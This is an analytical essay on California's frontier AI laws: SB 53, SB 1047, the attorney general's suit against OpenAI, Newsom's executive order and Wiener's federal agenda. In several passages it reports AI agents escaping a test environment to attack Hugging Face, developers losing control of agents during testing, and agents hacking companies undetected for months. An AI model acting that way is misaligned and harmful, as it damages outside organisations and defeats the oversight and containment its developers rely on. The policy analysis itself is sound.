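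OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to watch for model behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, mainly because it does not require anyone to be hurt.

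### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026. At the end of September he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community, such as pollution. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges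 that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it responded to subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaches its duties, but the older laws give the state other remedies as well. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total can exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty because courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled.

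SB 53 could still matter to the case because a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. If those policies were in its published framework, that failure would also violate SB 53.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its controls. The court has not yet ruled.

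Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's rules for developers, so four advocacy organisations turned to the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and seeks court orders instead of damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

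### What California has not yet decided

SB 53 leaves much to the officials who carry it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, identifies three early choices: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

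How much the duty to keep promises achieves depends on how detailed the promises are. The Midas Project could make a specific allegation because OpenAI had committed itself to numbered tiers. If the framework had said only that OpenAI would assess risks "as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had little to compare with the company's conduct. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, so companies have a reason to write vaguely unless officials ask for more detail.

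Sorting incidents requires staff who can tell a minor fault from an early sign of danger. The Carnegie report recommends that California build up its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The Office of Emergency Services interprets the law in a way that would leave the Hugging Face attack out of the office's first yearly summary. The office can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

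Even a reported incident may be hard to investigate. LaRoche points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. An attack by hundreds of agents can leave a very large record of their actions, most of it on the developer's computers. If the developer deletes that record in the ordinary course of business before the state asks for it, officials may have only the company's account.

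## The case for regulating developers of the most capable models, and the objections

Supporters of SB 1047 made the fullest public case for regulating AI developers in 2024. Scott Wiener argued it in letters to the bill's critics. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued it in the press. He also signed a joint letter with AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their case has four premises:

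1. The gravest dangers come from capabilities that a model carries into every use.
2. The developer is best placed to find and reduce those dangers, above all before it publishes the weights.
3. Law that acts only after harm comes too late when the harm is mass casualties.
4. The burden is small, because the rules cover few companies and most had already promised to take similar steps.

### Is danger a property of the model?

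In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) gave Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California who opposed the bill, two examples of the dangers he had in mind. A model might help someone create a new pathogen, or help attackers shut down the electric grid or the banking system. A model that can help create a pathogen keeps that ability when a customer turns it into a homework tutor. Rules for tutoring software would not cover that ability, so supporters wanted the law to require tests of the model itself.

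Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email can match an honest one word for word, with the harm lying in the website it links to, so a developer cannot train a model to refuse the dishonest request without also refusing the honest one. They concluded that most defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers.

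Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, also opposed SB 1047. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and said that regulators should control the applications rather than the technology. In TIME's *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (2024), he called enacting the bill a grave mistake. A Brookings article about misrepresentations of SB 1047 treated the choice between regulating development and regulating use as a genuine disagreement.

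The phishing example is convincing, but it doesn't extend to every danger. Millions of people need ordinary emails, but very few have a legitimate need for instructions on making a virus more contagious, so a developer can restrict those instructions with little inconvenience to its customers. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) took a middle position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted outside groups to keep testing models, as an early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do.

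Ng's comparison has a similar limit. The law already controls some materials, such as explosives and enriched uranium, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Whether a given model is more like a motor or an explosive depends on what it can do, and finding that out requires testing.

Neither objection accounts well for harm that a model causes without a malicious user. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no customer had deployed them. However, the attack doesn't prove that a model's weights alone determine how dangerous it is, because it also depended on a test environment that failed to contain the agents. The attack is a stronger argument for regulating what developers do with their models, including inside the company, than for regulating the models themselves.

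### What a developer can foresee

Developers can test a model before anyone else has it. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement backing SB 1047. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and the head of legal at xAI.

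Early testing matters most for open-weight models. In a Fortune article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Bengio (2024) described an open model that people were using on a large scale to make child sexual abuse images. The terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could not take the model back.

Bengio was answering Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later co-led California's working group. Li had also founded World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). She argued that no developer could predict every use of its model, and that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also expected the bill to discourage companies from sharing models, leaving university researchers with fewer to study. The California Chamber of Commerce went further in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts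 Innovation*, claiming that developers would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivable uses", even after someone else had broken the safeguards.

That was an exaggeration. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been liable merely because a criminal got past its safeguards. Li worried that developers would have to shut down open models running on other people's machines, but Wiener had already amended the bill to exclude copies outside the developer's control.

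Her concern about open models was better founded. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, said the bill would place undue burdens on open development and make startups more dependent on closed systems. Wiener denied that it would effectively ban open releases. He was right about models that lack dangerous capabilities. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards, its developer would have struggled to show reasonable care if it released the weights. Bengio more or less accepted this. He wrote that compliance would be no "trivial box-checking exercise" for far more advanced open models, and that a democratic process should weigh the risks against the benefits rather than leave the choice to the most reckless company.

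California's SB 53 didn't settle the question, since it has no duty of care. Europe has gone further. Bengio chaired the group of experts that drafted the EU Code of Practice's measures on technical risk mitigation. But even EU law can do little about weights published by a foreign company that does no business in the EU, since people can download them from anywhere.

### Evidence, liability and waiting

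SB 1047's critics said it dealt with speculation. Lofgren accused it of addressing "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting harms that were already visible. Wiener replied that the bill was about weapons and cyberattacks rather than human extinction. He cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about their own models. He also cited an expert who had tested one model's knowledge of biological weapons and found that it had improved from useless to "quite good" in a year. This was evidence of a trend, but it did not show that a model had yet given anyone a working weapon.

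*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but argued that they were probable and serious enough to justify testing. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, explained that early measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act if capabilities improve suddenly. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 later quoted this passage. An unnecessary precaution is the less harmful mistake if it only adds a few weeks of testing, but the difference is smaller if it keeps a useful model from being released.

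A separate objection was that existing law already deters carelessness. Wiener made much of this argument himself while trying to reassure startups. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), written to a startup investor and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he pointed out that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, large or small. He called SB 1047's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" by comparison. A critic could fairly ask why the state needed a new law.

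The best answer is that lawsuits work badly for very large harms. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Victims must also prove that the model contributed to the harm, and compensation cannot undo deaths. A duty to test applies before harm occurs. SB 1047 imposed such duties, but it was only partly preventive because its heaviest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat.

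The evidence for these dangers is stronger now than it was in 2024. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. It also cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. These events make the dangers hard to dismiss as science fiction, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely an attack with mass casualties is. Bengio and his co-signatories predicted that it would be more evident "within a year" that rejecting SB 1047's basic measures was a mistake, which was premature.

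### What the rules would cost

Wiener called SB 1047 "light touch". It required no licence, and its cost thresholds limited it to the largest models. The largest companies had already promised to test their models, first to the White House in 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Wiener wanted a law because such promises could change when a company's leadership or competition changed. Bengio added that a legal duty would put competitors on an equal footing. In New York, Alex Bores similarly defended the RAISE Act as a way to stop companies from abandoning safety plans when competition grew.

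If companies already do what a law requires, complying costs them little, but the law also changes little. It is useful when a company would otherwise break its commitments or never make them. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers suggests that such cases do occur, and that neglecting "light" duties can become expensive.

One objection is that some compliance costs are the same for small and large companies, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If writing a framework, testing models and filing reports cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, 1% at $500 million and 0.1% at $5 billion. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The objection is stronger against the EU rules because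 they have no such revenue threshold.

Critics also predicted that California would lose business. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that SB 1047 would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had withheld some from Europe. Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. His answer addresses relocation but not withheld models, since a company can keep its California customers without offering them its newest product.

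So far there is little sign that AI companies are leaving California. Newsom said the state had 32 of the top 50 in both his 2024 veto message and his 2026 order. But the state may have reused an old figure, and SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, the bill critics were attacking.

Lofgren's remaining complaint was that lawmakers were neglecting discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener replied that California usually deals with such problems one bill at a time, and he listed nine other bills then before the legislature, most of them on deepfakes, election material and labelling. His reply is reasonable as an account of how legislatures work, but it is weaker on discrimination, because AB 2930, the bill on his list that dealt with automated decisions, did not pass that year. A legislature can pass both model-based and use-based laws, but a model-based law does not replace use-based ones.

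### How AI companies changed their positions

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). After Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested, the company said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs" and that it could comply, Fortune (2024) reported.

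Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after the legislature had dropped the audit requirement. OpenAI opposed the bill. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies expressed support and called for a federal law. Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed and, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a political group that campaigned against Bores.

Until 2026, companies mostly became more supportive as the laws got weaker. That year, some began asking for stricter laws. OpenAI proposed wider incident reporting after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Newsom's order mentions company leaders who want the industry to slow down and the government to regulate it more strictly. Such support is useful evidence that companies think they can comply, but poor evidence that a law is well designed, since a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would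 struggle to meet.

### Newsom's veto and his later proposals

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that there was a problem to solve, said California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and called for safety protocols with enforceable consequences. He also thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose what to regulate. He said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, the bill was not based on empirical analysis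 of where AI capabilities were heading, might not keep pace with the technology, and could hold back useful innovation. He preferred the approach of the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and of the dozen or more bills he had just signed on specific, known risks.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. These criticisms are less contradictory than he suggested, because a law based on how models are used could cover a dangerous use of a small model and ignore a harmless use of a large one. But such a law could not easily stop a thief from stealing a model's weights, or control how a company tests a model it has not deployed.

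Two years later Newsom asked for measures stronger than those he had vetoed. Order N-9-26 told state agencies to study four changes to the law:

- placing independent inspectors inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers;
- requiring outside verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
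- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases of lost control.

The order also set 2027 deadlines for putting SB 813 and AB 1405 into effect. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues had supported SB 813 in an open letter, saying its system of independent verifiers could adapt as the technology changed.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not give the state this kind of emergency authority.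 The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the summary describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The advisers included law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield, who had also signed the letter for SB 813, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

The change addresses Newsom's complaint about evidence better than it addresses his other complaints, because by 2026 he had actual incidents to consider as well as the forecasts and test results available in 2024. But incidents alone cannot show whether the new measures are technically feasible and likely to work, which was the question in the order. Independent verifiers may also help with his worry about keeping pace with the technology, if they can update their tests faster than the legislature can amend a statute.

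Standards for all AI companies would address the gap he saw around smaller models, but they would remove the small-company exemption that Wiener had cited to show that the burden was light. The recommendations would also hinder innovation more than SB 1047 would have, and the state's assurance that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin" is not an estimate of that effect.

Newsom's 2024 objection about deployment applies more strongly to the new proposals than it did to SB 1047. Tests during training take place before a model is in use anywhere, so there is no setting to assess. A cap on self-improvement would restrict work inside the company. An emergency shutdown would cut off hackers, but also people drafting letters and perhaps a hospital that relies on the same model. There is a good reason to regulate models before deployment, because agents that escape during a test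 do harm before anyone deploys them. This is a reason to think the objection was mistaken, at least for dangers of this kind, but it does not show how the proposals could meet it.

The recommendations are not yet law. The legislature would have to pass them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would probably decide whether to sign.

### Wiener's position since his election to Congress

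Wiener won the San Francisco seat of retiring congresswoman Nancy Pelosi in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he wants a powerful federal AI regulator, mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a kill switch. In 2024 he had called "kill switch" an "evocative but misleading" description of his own bill. He opposes broad federal preemption because states can try out different laws.

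Wiener has since gone further. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 3 December he called for "very strong action" within the new Congress's first 100 days. He wants to block recursive self-improvement at least until strong safeguards exist. He would also cap the computing power that companies devote to research, development and training, and direct more of it to consumer products and safety research. These measures would regulate the company as a whole, because they would control how it divides its resources among all its models. Wiener can no longer defend his programme by saying that it requires little more than companies have promised, so he has to argue that the danger justifies a heavy burden.

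Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic, spent more than $3 million supporting Scott Wiener's campaign. His opponent Connie Chan questioned his independence at a debate (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Wiener said that the group backed him because of his record on AI legislation. His latest proposals are hard to see as a favour to Anthropic, because a cap on training would restrict the company's own work, although a cap could also protect established developers from new competitors.

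Wiener hopes to join a select committee on AI if House Democrats create one. As a first-term member, he will have limited power to set the agenda, as Pho (2026) noted after the election in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*. Wiener says he is only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress will act.
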